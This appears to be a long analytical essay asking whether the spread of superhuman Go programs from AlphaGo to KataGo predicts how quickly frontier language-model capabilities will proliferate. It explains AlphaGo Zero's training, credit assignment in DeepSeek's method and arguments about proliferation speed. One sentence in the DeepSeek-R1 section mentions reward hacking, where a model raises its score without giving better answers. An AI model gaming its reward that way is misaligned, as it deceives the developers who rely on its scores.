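# Does the spread of superhuman Go programs predict how fast frontier AI capabilities spread?

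## How superhuman Go play spread, 2016 to 2020

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Surrounded stones come off the board, and the player who controls more of it at the end wins. Programmers struggled with Go for decades. The search methods that beat the world chess champion in 1997 did badly at Go because a player may have more than 300 places to put a stone, a game runs to hundreds of moves, and nobody could write down a reliable rule for who is ahead halfway through. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program made by the London AI laboratory Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

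DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but by the end of 2016 a Chinese company had a program that could beat top professionals. A little over two years after AlphaGo's match, anyone could download a program that had won every game it played against top professionals.

The spread of superhuman Go play is a small, well-documented example of how an AI capability spreads. A few companies build the strongest language models, and much depends on how soon everyone else can match them. If a new ability reaches the whole world in two years, rules that bind only the leading developers are effective for two years at most. The question here is whether the Go record is a sound basis for forecasting how fast such abilities will spread.

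*Proliferation* is the spread of a capability from the developer that first had it to other developers and the public. The *frontier* is the highest level of capability any developer has reached by a given date. A *lag* is the time between the first system reaching a level of performance and the first follower reaching it, and a lag figure means little unless it comes with the follower's name and the dates. *Replication* means independently building a system of comparable performance, with or without the original's published method. Downloading a finished program therefore counts as proliferation but not replication, and in Go the two happened at different times.

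### How AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero worked

Until 2006 the best Go programs were about as strong as an average amateur, according to the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto in *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*. Monte Carlo tree search appeared that year. It builds a tree of possible moves and replies, and judges a position by playing many fast, partly random games from there to the end and counting the wins. Programs using it reached the level of a strong amateur and then plateaued.

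AlphaGo added two neural networks, a policy network and a value network (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward for winning. It trained the value network to predict the winner when the policy network played itself. During a game, the policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves, and the value network helped judge the positions those moves led to.

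AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network with parameters $\theta$. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns a probability for every move, $p$, and a number, $v$, estimating whether the player to move will win.

The tree search then improves on the network's first impression. For each move in a game the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, always taking the move $a$ with the highest value of

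$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average of the evaluations so far of positions reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%. After five visits to the first move, its bonus has shrunk to 0.6/6, or 0.1, which equals the untried second move's bonus of 0.1/1. From then on, the choice between them depends on what the search has found. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it once, and the program updates the averages along the path.

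At the end the program counts visits. The more often the search went down a move, the higher that move's probability in a new list, $\pi$. Because $\pi$ comes from looking ahead, it usually favours much stronger moves than $p$ does, and the training method rests on that difference. The program plays both sides of a game in this way (this is *self-play*) and stores each position with its $\pi$ and with the eventual result $z$, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

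$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the winner. The second brings the moves the network suggests without search closer to those the search selected. The third keeps the parameters small, which guards against overfitting. Training starts from entirely random play, and each adjusted network improves the next round of searches, which then produce better games for further training.

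After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours and 4.9 million games it beat that version 100–0. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. When the larger network played the move it ranked highest, without search, its rating was 3,055, so search still added about 2,100 points at the end of training.

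Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attributed the gain to the program no longer being limited by human knowledge. The change also meant that anyone hoping to repeat the work needed the rules, the paper and a great many chips, but no collection of expert games. Two months later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) simplified the method further in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They called the new version AlphaZero and showed that it also worked for chess and for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. That run used 5,000 of Google's own AI chips just to generate the games.

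### The companies and volunteers who followed

The Chinese internet company Tencent started work on Fine Art, the first serious rival to AlphaGo, before most people had heard of AlphaGo. DeepMind's program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, but DeepMind kept the result quiet until its paper appeared on 27 January 2016. The next day, a Tencent vice president messaged the engineer Liu Yongsheng to ask whether he felt confident about building a Go program, and suggested starting with chess if he didn't. Liu told this story to the technology news site Synced, which also gave dates for the project's progress. A first demo ran on 4 March, five days before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol began, and played like a middling amateur. Fine Art beat its first professional on 23 August. In November it split two games with Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, and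 won five out of six against Park Junghwan, the Korean number one.

Thirteen people did this in about a year. Liu said the program's architecture more or less followed the January 2016 paper, with some of the team's own inventions, and that the program ran on fewer resources than DeepMind had reported. Like the first AlphaGo, it learned from both human games and self-play.

The November results come from Tencent's own online platform and include only eight games against the two best-known opponents. Fine Art won 76% of the 534 games it had played there by 9 March 2017, many of them while it was still weak. From mid-February, its win rate against national and world champions settled at around 90%. On 19 March it won the UEC Cup in Tokyo, the main tournament for Go programs, ahead of Japan's DeepZenGo. Sheila Yu reported for the news site TechNode that the organisers had also invited AlphaGo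 but the invitation was declined, so Fine Art was never tested directly against the leading program.

Clearer evidence came on 17 January 2018, when Fine Art beat Ke Jie in 77 moves after giving him a two-stone handicap, which let him start with two stones on the board. According to the International Go Federation's report, *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*, the program had won 30 of 34 such games against professionals since an upgrade a week earlier. A program that can give the best human player two stones and win is plainly superhuman.

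None of this gave the public a strong program. Tencent kept Fine Art to itself, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo. Pascutto, who had last played Go almost 20 years earlier and thought he had been a weak player even then, took the first step toward a public program. On 25 October 2017, a week after the AlphaGo Zero paper, he released the code of Leela Zero, a free program built to the paper's description, but without a trained network. In the accompanying notes, he estimated that recomputing DeepMind's network on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, and asked for volunteers to share the work.

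From 10 November on, about 500 people a day lent their computers to Leela Zero, according to *Belgian reinvents Leela Zero and upsets Chinese professionals as go gets overhaul*, a feature in the Shanghai newspaper Shine. The program's developer, Gian-Carlo Pascutto, had expected perhaps ten. About four months later it was beating strong professionals, though it still made some very amateurish mistakes. In the European Go Federation's interview *Gian-Carlo Pascutto*, dated 24 May 2018, he said that Leela Zero had surely surpassed humans by then and could beat strong professionals on a home desktop. This was his own judgment and was not based on a formal match.

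Facebook did arrange formal games. Its researchers had set out early in 2018 to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, and on 2 May they released both the code and the trained network of ELF OpenGo. Tian and Zitnick (2018), in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, reported 14 wins and no losses against four of the world's top 30 players. The program ran on a single graphics processor (GPU) at 50 seconds a move, while the humans could think as long as they liked. It also beat Leela Zero's network of a week before, until then the strongest program open to the public, by 198 games to 2. (Facebook first announced 200–0, then found that it had given Leela Zero too little time and replayed the series.)

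In February 2019, *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) gave a fuller account, including the final score of 20–0 against the professionals, with five games against each player. The players ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, and Facebook paid them, with a significant bonus for beating the program. This is much better evidence than anything available for Fine Art in 2016 or Leela Zero in early 2018. Tian, Ma and colleagues also acknowledged that the team had changed its code while training the 2018 network, so nobody, including Facebook, could reproduce it. The 2019 release replaced that network with one from a clean run, about 150 Elo points stronger, which Facebook's *FAIR open-sources new ELF OpenGo data set, research, and insights* (2019) described as completely retrained. The public therefore had a superhuman player nine months before it had a documented recipe for making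 that player. Facebook's researchers still had to choose several settings themselves because DeepMind's papers left out details such as the constant that balances $Q$ against $U$ in the search.

By this time there were several such programs. Tencent had released a second one, PhoenixGo, and the reinforcement learning textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that anyone can download its trained network. Tian and colleagues also list the open programs AQ and MiniGo, and the proprietary programs Golaxy, Dolbaram and Baduki. Pascutto found it ironic that by May 2018 Google's TensorFlow team, Facebook and to some extent Tencent had opened their Go work, while DeepMind's original team had not.

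The last step was to reduce the hardware needed for training to what a small project could obtain. David Wu, of the trading firm Jane Street, first posted *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, a paper on a program called KataGo, in February 2019. The November 2020 version (Wu 2020) reports that KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days of training on fewer than 30 GPUs. Facebook had used 2,000 GPUs to train ELF OpenGo. KataGo's code and superhuman networks are free to download.

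| Date | Event | Months after the Lee Sedol match | Who could run the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 | 0 | DeepMind |
| November 2016 | Fine Art draws 1–1 with Ke Jie and beats Park Junghwan 5–1 | 8 | Tencent |
| March 2017 | Fine Art wins the UEC Cup | 12 | Tencent |
| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero; Pascutto releases Leela Zero's code | 19 | DeepMind; anyone for Leela Zero, as yet untrained |
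| January 2018 | Fine Art beats Ke Jie at a two-stone handicap | 22 | Tencent |
| About March 2018 | Leela Zero beats strong professionals | 24 | Anyone |
| May 2018 | Facebook releases ELF OpenGo after a 14–0 record against professionals | 26 | Anyone |
| February 2019 | Facebook releases the retrained ELF OpenGo; Wu posts the first KataGo paper | 35 | Anyone |
| November 2020 | Wu's revised paper documents the 19-day run on fewer than 30 GPUs | 56 | Anyone |

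### Eight months or four years

The lag depends on which program and milestone we choose from this table. For rival companies, the relevant program is Fine Art. The lag is 8 months to its games on level terms with the world's best players, 12 months to the tournament, and 22 months to proof that no human could keep up with it. For programs people could run on their own computers, the lag is just under 26 months. ELF OpenGo was the first program open to all with solid evidence of superhuman play, though Leela Zero may have reached that level a few weeks earlier.

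The starting date is also debatable. Because AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, a strict reader might date superhuman play from its successor, AlphaGo Master, which had won 60 straight online games against top professionals by early January 2017. That shortens the gap before ELF OpenGo to 16 months. Counting from the publication of AlphaGo Zero, whose method Facebook reproduced, shortens it to six and a half months. This last figure measures only how long replication took after the method was published, and excludes the preceding 19 months, when DeepMind was still developing it.

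For an individual who wants to train a superhuman Go program and not merely run one, KataGo implies a lag of 35 to 56 months, depending on which version of Wu's paper one counts. Wu was hardly a typical individual, though, because he used more than two dozen data-centre GPUs. He mentions several people who trained networks from scratch on a single GPU within days, but those networks only reached the level of strong or top amateurs. Training a superhuman program on one home machine had therefore not been demonstrated by the end of 2020, although such a machine could run one in 2018.

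The choice among these dates may matter, because there is some evidence that public access had effects of its own. The essayist Henrik Karlsson, drawing on research by Shin, Kim and Kim, points out that the moves of human professionals began to improve about 18 months after AlphaGo's victory, around the time Leela Zero came out. Karlsson guesses that direct access to a program helped by letting players see a great many examples of how it plays. A Go player who commented on the essay put more weight on being able to try out alternative moves and see the program's replies, which a fixed set of AlphaGo game records does not allow. The timing fits only loosely, because Leela Zero started from random play in November 2017 and took months to become a useful teacher, and the 60 games of AlphaGo Master had been available for study since January 2017. Still, on any reasonable count, more than a year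 passed between one company demonstrating the capability and everyone being able to use it.

The frontier also advanced during this period. Around the time Fine Art was winning some games and losing others against the best humans, AlphaGo Master was rated more than 1,100 Elo points above the version that beat Lee Sedol. Tian and colleagues judged their final network arguably comparable to DeepMind's 20-block networks, the size trained for three days, but did not claim it was comparable to the network trained for 40 days. By then, though, DeepMind had retired AlphaGo from play against humans, so other developers were catching up to a frontier that had largely stopped advancing.

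If one company's language model reached a new level, someone who knew only this history would probably expect a well-funded rival to match it within about a year, a free version to appear in about two, and a small team to be able to train its own within three to five. They would also expect keeping the code secret to make little difference, as long as the method was public. Whether they would be right depends on how much of the Go timetable reflected how AI capabilities spread in general and how much was specific to Go.

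## The case that Go shows how fast frontier AI will spread

People who expect AI capabilities to spread quickly tend to describe the same process, which fits the Go record well. A public success proves that a goal can be reached, so rivals put money and people into reaching it. They need fewer experiments than the leader did because they already know roughly what works. Better methods and faster chips then lower the cost until a small group can afford to do the same. If this always happens, no company will keep an ability exclusive to its language model for long.

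Hardly anyone has explicitly used Go to predict how fast language models will spread. The researcher Eric Jang comes closest. Others have made general arguments about how AI spreads without mentioning Go, or have drawn a different lesson from Go.

### What rivals learn from a public success

Proof that something is possible might matter so much because it can make an attempt worth funding. Suppose a superhuman Go program would be worth \$30 million to a company, and an attempt to build one would cost \$10 million. If the company's engineers give the attempt a 20% chance of success, the expected return is \$6 million, less than the cost, so the company shouldn't try. After someone else succeeds, the engineers might raise their estimate to 80%, even though nobody has told them how to build the program. The expected return would then be \$24 million, making the decision easy.

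Tencent seems to have followed AlphaGo quickly. Quartz reported that its AI lab began work on a Go program in March 2016, around the time AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Caixin Global's *Tencent Throws Computing Muscle Into Go* (2017) described the program, Fine Art, as less than a year old when it won the UEC Cup in March 2017. Liu Yongsheng, who worked on Fine Art, puts the start in January 2016, the day after DeepMind's paper appeared, and his date is probably the right one. The paper reported that a program had beaten a professional and also explained how it worked, so the start of Fine Art can't show how much effect the news of the win would have had by itself.

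Later events make it somewhat easier to separate the effect of showing that a result is possible from the effect of publishing the method. In January 2017, AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins showed that a program could be far stronger than any professional, but DeepMind had not yet explained how. Later that year its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Fine Art and Japan's DeepZenGo had used similar deep-learning techniques to reach about 9-dan, the top professional rank. According to the American Go Association, he also expected other companies to learn from DeepMind's next paper. Fine Art beat Ke Jie with a two-stone handicap in his favor a full year after Master's winning streak, but less than three months after the AlphaGo Zero paper came out. That timing suggests that the published method mattered more than the demonstration, though the upgrade behind Fine Art's win may not have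 drawn on the paper at all.

Gregory Allen, then an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, responded to the win by calling Fine Art "yet more proof of the stunning progress China has made" in AI. The quotation appears in *China's Tencent AI Program Beats Go World Champion* (Law, 2018), which credits WIRED as one of its sources. Allen was commenting on China and did not predict how fast anything else would spread. Still, his reading supports the case for fast proliferation, because a company in another country had built a plainly superhuman program within two years, without DeepMind's code. Because Fine Art largely followed DeepMind's published design, it is good evidence that Tencent could carry out a known plan, which is enough for proliferation, but poor evidence that Tencent could have come up with the plan itself.

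Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made the existence-proof argument about language models. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asked why AI models had suddenly become good at coding. Altman said OpenAI had wondered why several developers reached that point at about the same time. He mentioned better reasoning, more data and user feedback, then added that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier to go do it with vigor". This is weak evidence that knowing something is possible helps other developers follow. They had little time to follow one another, and shared causes, such as similar data, would explain the timing at least as well.

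Altman also told would-be competitors that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that it was their job to try anyway. ZME Science recalled the remark after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

The leader also has some control over when rivals see proof that a capability is possible. Altman recalled that OpenAI's staff used GPT-4 for about eight months before its release, and almost nobody outside the company knew about it. DeepMind had likewise held back the news of its win over Fan Hui. If a public success prompts rivals to start work, they start after the announcement, so a lag measured from the first working system includes the time the leader kept it secret.

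### Why the second attempt costs less

Eric Jang, who has worked on robotics at Google and 1X Technologies, spent part of a sabbatical rebuilding a strong Go program. He described the project in May 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*. The company Prime Intellect donated about \$10,000 of computing. Jang spent roughly \$4,000 of it on exploratory research and \$3,000 on the final training run, and kept some of the rest to run the finished program online. His best model wins 77% of its games against a recent release of KataGo, according to his project page, *AutoGo*.

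Jang concluded from this that being the first to do something always takes much more compute than catching up, and said it is "the same story playing out in LLMs", or large language models. His explanation is that pioneers care most about getting the thing to work, so they willingly waste compute to save time and economise only once the runs become expensive. Followers know what they are aiming for and can start from something strong that already exists.

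Jang also found that newer chips reduced the need for some of the ingenuity earlier programs had required. Half as many current desktop GPUs could do the work of the data-centre GPUs used for KataGo, and several of KataGo's methods for saving compute were unnecessary once the new program had a strong opponent to learn from. Starting on a small 9-by-9 board shortened the slow early phase of training. AI coding agents did much of the work. Jang thought they were very good at running experiments and tuning settings, but poor at choosing what to try next or noticing a dead end. DeepMind had no such help in 2016, so AI progress may be making old results easier to repeat.

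Jang's program learned by playing against KataGo, and at the time of the interview he was still checking whether he could do the first stage from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero had. The few thousand dollars is therefore the cost of catching up with a strong program that someone else had already released for free. The 77% figure could also overstate the program's general strength, because a program trained to beat one opponent may have learned that opponent's particular weaknesses. And because the rebuild came ten years after the Lee Sedol match, it shows how far the cost fell but is little help in predicting whether followers will appear after one year or five.

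Jang's own explanation raises another difficulty. If followers can save a lot of compute because pioneers were free to waste it, they should save less when pioneers have to be efficient. Jang pointed out that developers have to use compute efficiently when a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so followers of a frontier language model may find less waste to remove than followers of AlphaGo did.

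*Is the cat out of the bag*, an essay adapted from a memo of April 2025, makes a more general case without using Go. It argues that AI techniques are usually simple once someone has found them, and that competent outsiders could see the rough outline of several recent advances years ahead. If one developer builds a very powerful AI, others should be able to reproduce it "in relatively short order", roughly as soon as they can raise a comparable amount of money. Facebook and Tencent could afford to match the spending on AlphaGo Zero, but far fewer organisations can match the spending of a leading language-model developer.

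The essay also ranks the factors that help followers catch up. Theft, leaks and deliberate releases come first, then training on a leader's outputs, then cheaper computing. Technical details in papers and blog posts come fifth. DeepMind's papers helped followers a great deal in Go, but if the ranking is right, language-model developers could lose their exclusive abilities even if they stopped publishing. The ranking is the author's rough judgment, though, and the essay warns that very tight security could weaken some of these effects.

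### Cryptography and proliferation by default

Felix Choussat makes the strongest general version of the argument in a series of essays about AI and cheap weapons. Choussat expects powerful AI to proliferate if governments don't intervene much, and thinks cryptography is a better historical comparison than nuclear weapons. According to *AI and Cheap Weapons*, governments once controlled cryptography because of its strategic value, but lost control when the computing needed to run it became extremely cheap.

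For about thirty years after the Second World War, the American and British governments did most of the serious work on codes. Few others had the specialised machines or mainframe computers. In the late 1970s, academic researchers published methods, including RSA, that let strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. British government researchers had already discovered much of this, but keeping it secret did not stop others from rediscovering it. Ordinary people still had to wait until the early 1990s for home computers fast enough to make much use of RSA. By 2000, the American government's attempts to restrict strong encryption had largely collapsed.

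Choussat sees the same features in AI. A model is expensive to develop and trivial to copy, and the cost of producing one at a given level of capability falls as chips and algorithms improve. Secrecy and export controls can delay the spread, but Choussat thinks stopping it permanently would require states to act against other developers who try to build the same thing.

The analogy supports the direction of the forecast much better than its speed. RSA took about fifteen years to go from publication to use on home computers, while a free superhuman Go program appeared a little over two years after AlphaGo's match. Choussat's own projections for AI are not especially fast either. In one worked example, a leading company can afford to train an AI that matches human scientists by the early 2030s, and the price falls to a few million dollars around the end of that decade. The comparison also overstates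 the case for fast proliferation, because a programmer can write a working version of RSA from a description, but someone with a description of a language model still has to pay to train it.

### What this view predicts for language models

This argument mixes a weak claim with a strong one. The weak claim is that frontier abilities do not stay exclusive to their first developer. The strong claim is that they spread on roughly the Go timetable, so we should expect a rival to match a new ability in about one year and the public to have it in about two.

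Even the weak claim, that abilities always get out, matters for policy. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) points out that many proposed safeguards assume the dangerous models will be large, closed and trained on computing clusters that governments can track. It names small models, hidden models, decentralised training and open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) among the developments that undermine this assumption. If the weak claim is true, such safeguards will work only for a limited time, and governments would need the strong claim to estimate how long.

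The weak claim is hard to test as it stands, because its defenders can answer any counterexample by saying that more time is needed. A fair test needs a deadline. For example, it would be a real problem for the weak claim if, at the end of 2026, only one company still had some ability that language models first acquired in 2023. The strong claim is much easier to refute. It predicts lags of about one and two years after the public demonstration of each new level of performance. Lags that grew as training became more expensive would count against it. So would lags of only a few months, because frontier AI would then be spreading faster than Go programs did.

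The writer Gwern Branwen gave a rough timescale for this in a January 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025). Branwen speculated that OpenAI might have moved beyond ordinary cutting-edge work, "which everyone else will replicate in a few years", to AI that could keep improving itself. "A few years" is looser than the strong claim. The post compares OpenAI's progress to AlphaGo's rising ratings, but that comparison is about how fast one developer's systems improve, not how fast others catch up. The post also describes a case in which even the weak claim could fail, because rivals might never reach the frontier if a leader's AI improved itself quickly enough.

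Go is only one case, which is too little evidence for the strong claim about how fast frontier AI will spread. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all built on the AlphaGo Zero method, so they are closer to one observation than to three. One case also can't show how much lags vary between capabilities, and the cryptography example suggests that they vary a lot. Go may also come to mind as an example because superhuman Go programs spread so quickly, which would make it unrepresentative.

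A defender can reply that the mechanism carries over even if the two-year figure does not. In both Go and language models, rivals respond when someone shows that a capability is possible, followers avoid some of the leader's mistakes, and costs fall. This is a good defense of the weak claim, but it gives up the strong one. If the rate depends on how much the leader reveals, how expensive the training is and how easily a follower can tell that its system works, two years is what those conditions produced in Go. To expect two years again, we would need reason to think that language models are about as easy to copy as Go programs were.

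## The case that Go was unusually easy to copy

Anyone who wanted to match AlphaGo Zero needed the rules of Go, DeepMind's paper and enough chips. Matching a leading language model also takes an enormous amount of text, some way of judging answers, and practice tasks that somebody has to build. On this view, Go programs spread quickly because nearly everything followers needed was freely available, so the two-year lag is a poor guide to how fast general systems will spread.

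The points behind this argument date from the months around AlphaGo Zero's publication. In October 2017 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the program in Scientific American's *AI versus AI* but warned against concluding that "we've learned something general about thinking". He expected the approach to fail in language understanding and robotics, where "there isn't a clear objective function" (a precise measure of success for the program to maximise). A few months later the computer scientist Pedro Domingos called games "a very, very unusual thing" in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018).

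Etzioni and Domingos were talking about whether DeepMind's method would work outside games, not about how fast rivals would catch up. Applying their comments to rivals' speed requires a further inference, that if the method relies on things only games provide ready-made, a follower in another field has to obtain them some other way. Etzioni's forecast has held up fairly well. Language models learned to handle language mainly by predicting text that people had written, and hardly at all by playing against themselves.

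### Unlimited games and an exact score

A short program can apply the rules of Go perfectly and work out the position after any move with very little computation. With such a simulator, a follower can make as much training data as its chips allow. Wu's main KataGo run generated 241 million training examples from 4.2 million games against itself and used no human games. The same is true of chess. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes training a program from random play in two and a half days on one machine with eight GPUs. The program reached a rating of 3,251 on a scale based on Stockfish, a leading chess engine.

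Few tasks outside games have a simulator this good. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that the famous self-play results all came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulations of robot arms miss details of how surfaces touch, so a robot learning to screw on a bottle cap needs practice with real bottles. Language-model developers start from text that people wrote, which they collect from the web or license from its owners. A model can write more text, but that text doesn't come with a reliable measure of its quality, as a finished game of Go does with its result.

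The simulator explains less of Tencent's success than of the volunteers' and Facebook's. Tencent's Fine Art, which learned partly from human games, was level with the best professionals before DeepMind showed that a program could learn without such games. But data was not much of a barrier in Go even before programs learned from self-play alone. Tencent probably had little trouble getting human games, because plenty of them were online. The first AlphaGo learned from about 160,000 games played on an internet Go server, according to DeepMind's 2016 paper.

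Go games are also easy to score automatically. Human players end a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and that takes judgment. Programs usually train under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give each side a point for every stone it has on the board and every empty point that connects only to its own stones. Applying these rules takes no judgment, so nobody can dispute the result or has to pay a judge. Eric Jang explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the rules can credit White with stones any human would consider lost, so the programs have to play on and capture them.

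A follower can use the same score to check its own work. During KataGo's training, a new network had to win at least 100 of 200 test games against the current one before replacing it. Self-play also keeps practice at a suitable difficulty, because each side faces an opponent about as strong as itself. Language-model developers have to set the difficulty themselves, because a model learns nothing from comparing its attempts at a task if it always fails or always succeeds.

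Many things people want from a language model have no exact score. For general requests, DeepSeek trained its R1 model with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers a judge would prefer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made 66,000 pairs of answers to train the reward model. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled to offset any bias toward the answer in one position. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. This problem hardly arises in Go, where the score is the goal. Still, DeepSeek got its preference judgments from a model it already owned, so the cost of judges was probably not a serious obstacle for a company like it.

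Programmers had the rules and the score for decades before AlphaGo, but Go was still hard to master. These conveniences made AlphaGo's success easy to repeat once DeepMind had published the missing part.

### Assigning credit for a win

The credit assignment problem is working out which decisions were responsible for a result. It arises in both a 200-move game of Go and a 10,000-token answer to a mathematics problem, where tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Both lengths are realistic, since *Learning to Play* gives an average of about 250 moves for a game of Go, and R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions.

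Suppose that at move 80 the network gives a 60% probability to a move that looks strong but lets the opponent capture a large group, and 10% to a safer move. After 1,600 simulations, the search has found the opponent's reply, and 70% of its visits have gone to the safer move. Training uses these visit shares as the target for that position, which pushes the network toward 70% for the safer move. At most other turns, the visit shares are close to the network's probabilities, so training changes little. One game yields 200 of these targets, and they are useful whether the player won or lost.

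The language model gets much vaguer feedback. In DeepSeek's method the model writes 16 answers to the same question. Counting only correctness, a right answer earns a reward $r$ of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then works out an advantage for each answer $i$, which measures how much better it did than the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

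If four answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in a right answer more likely and every token in a wrong answer less likely, in proportion to these numbers. Even if a single step of 50 tokens decided whether an answer was right, the other 9,950 tokens get the same advantage as that step. If a wrong answer started with an excellent idea and ended with an arithmetic slip, training discourages both equally.

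This works because the mistakes tend to cancel. Four times 1.73 about equals twelve times 0.58, so the pushes on a phrase that appears in all 16 answers add up to roughly zero, while the pushes on a step found only in the right answers all point the same way. It takes many answers for the noise to average out. As Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

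Longer tasks make it harder to tell which actions deserve a reward or penalty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that a model working as an agent, using tools over many turns, routinely produces more than 100,000 tokens before it gets a reward. If a wrong tool call on the third turn makes the task fail, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty.

Go would have the same problem without the search. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang imagined two equally strong programs playing 100 games of 300 moves each, with training that only imitates the winner. One program wins 51 games, and the extra win comes from a single good move. That leaves one useful example among about 30,000 moves. Jang thought millions of games would eventually produce a usable signal, but that learning this way would be far less efficient.

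The search takes a lot of computing, though. At 1,600 simulations a move, a 200-move game takes up to 320,000 evaluations of the network, while a language model takes about 10,000 to write a 10,000-token answer. Go programs turn this computing into detailed feedback, which suited followers who could get chips but had little else.

Even in Go, some of the training feedback is vague. The network learns to forecast the winner from what Wu calls "only one noisy binary result per entire game". KataGo therefore also learns to predict who will own each point on the board at the end, so if it misjudges one corner, the correction applies to that corner. Language-model researchers are looking for ways to give similarly specific feedback. Hübotter and colleagues show a model the error messages from its failed program, have it reassess each token of the attempt, and train it toward the revised judgments.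 On a set of competitive programming problems, a fairly small model trained this way reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of DeepSeek's method.

Poor credit assignment makes training more expensive for everyone, including the leader. It lengthens the lag only if the leader has found a remedy that followers can't copy. Leaders may well have private remedies, but many others are public. Zhang lists 56 methods published between January 2024 and July 2026. I therefore think this feature helps explain Go's low cost more than its short lag.

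### Why the search does not carry over simply

Jang explains why the tree search that worked in Go is hard to use for training language models. AlphaGo Zero gives each move a bonus that shrinks with every visit, which only makes sense if the program returns to the same move many times. A typical Go position has around 200 legal moves, most of them plainly bad, so 1,600 simulations can test the good ones thoroughly. But a language model asked 1,600 times for the next step of an argument may produce 1,600 different sentences. Nearly every visit count would then stay at one, and the search would have no average to rely on. Single tokens do repeat, but Jang suspects that searching over them would favour obvious thoughts that are correct but don't solve the problem.

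The other difficulty is judging an unfinished attempt. A Go program can learn to judge who is winning halfway through a game, because finished games provide exact results and the endgame is easy to score. Judging whether half an argument is going well is much harder. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried an AlphaGo-style search and ran into both problems. The company limited how far the search could extend each step, which could leave the model stuck on mediocre solutions, and it struggled to train a network to judge partial answers. The search could still improve answers when it used a ready-made network for this, but DeepSeek could not get AlphaGo's cycle of search and training to keep improving the model.

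One way around the second difficulty is to finish the answer many times from each step and count the successes, as Go programs did before AlphaGo. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tried this on a math problem and used up to 20 million tokens for a single search tree, costing about \$100.

Researchers have since made some progress. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search in training by treating each chunk of 256 tokens as a move, which limits the tree's depth to about 64 moves. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) found that AlphaZero's search became less accurate on two sets of arithmetic problems once it ran more than a moderate number of simulations. Using a different rule for choosing what to explore fixed this without changing the model, so part of the obstacle was the search rule rather than language in general. Jang said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that "the jury is still out"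 and that looking ahead might return in another form.

### What a follower has to build or buy

A Go program only has to win games, so a copy that wins is good enough. People expect a language model to write letters, follow instructions and fix software as well as solve equations, and a lab trying to match one needs data for all of these tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning only on questions with checkable answers, and it solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, close to R1's 79.8%. But on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to general requests, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. Much of that gap came from the examples of good answers and the preference rewards that DeepSeek added for R1.

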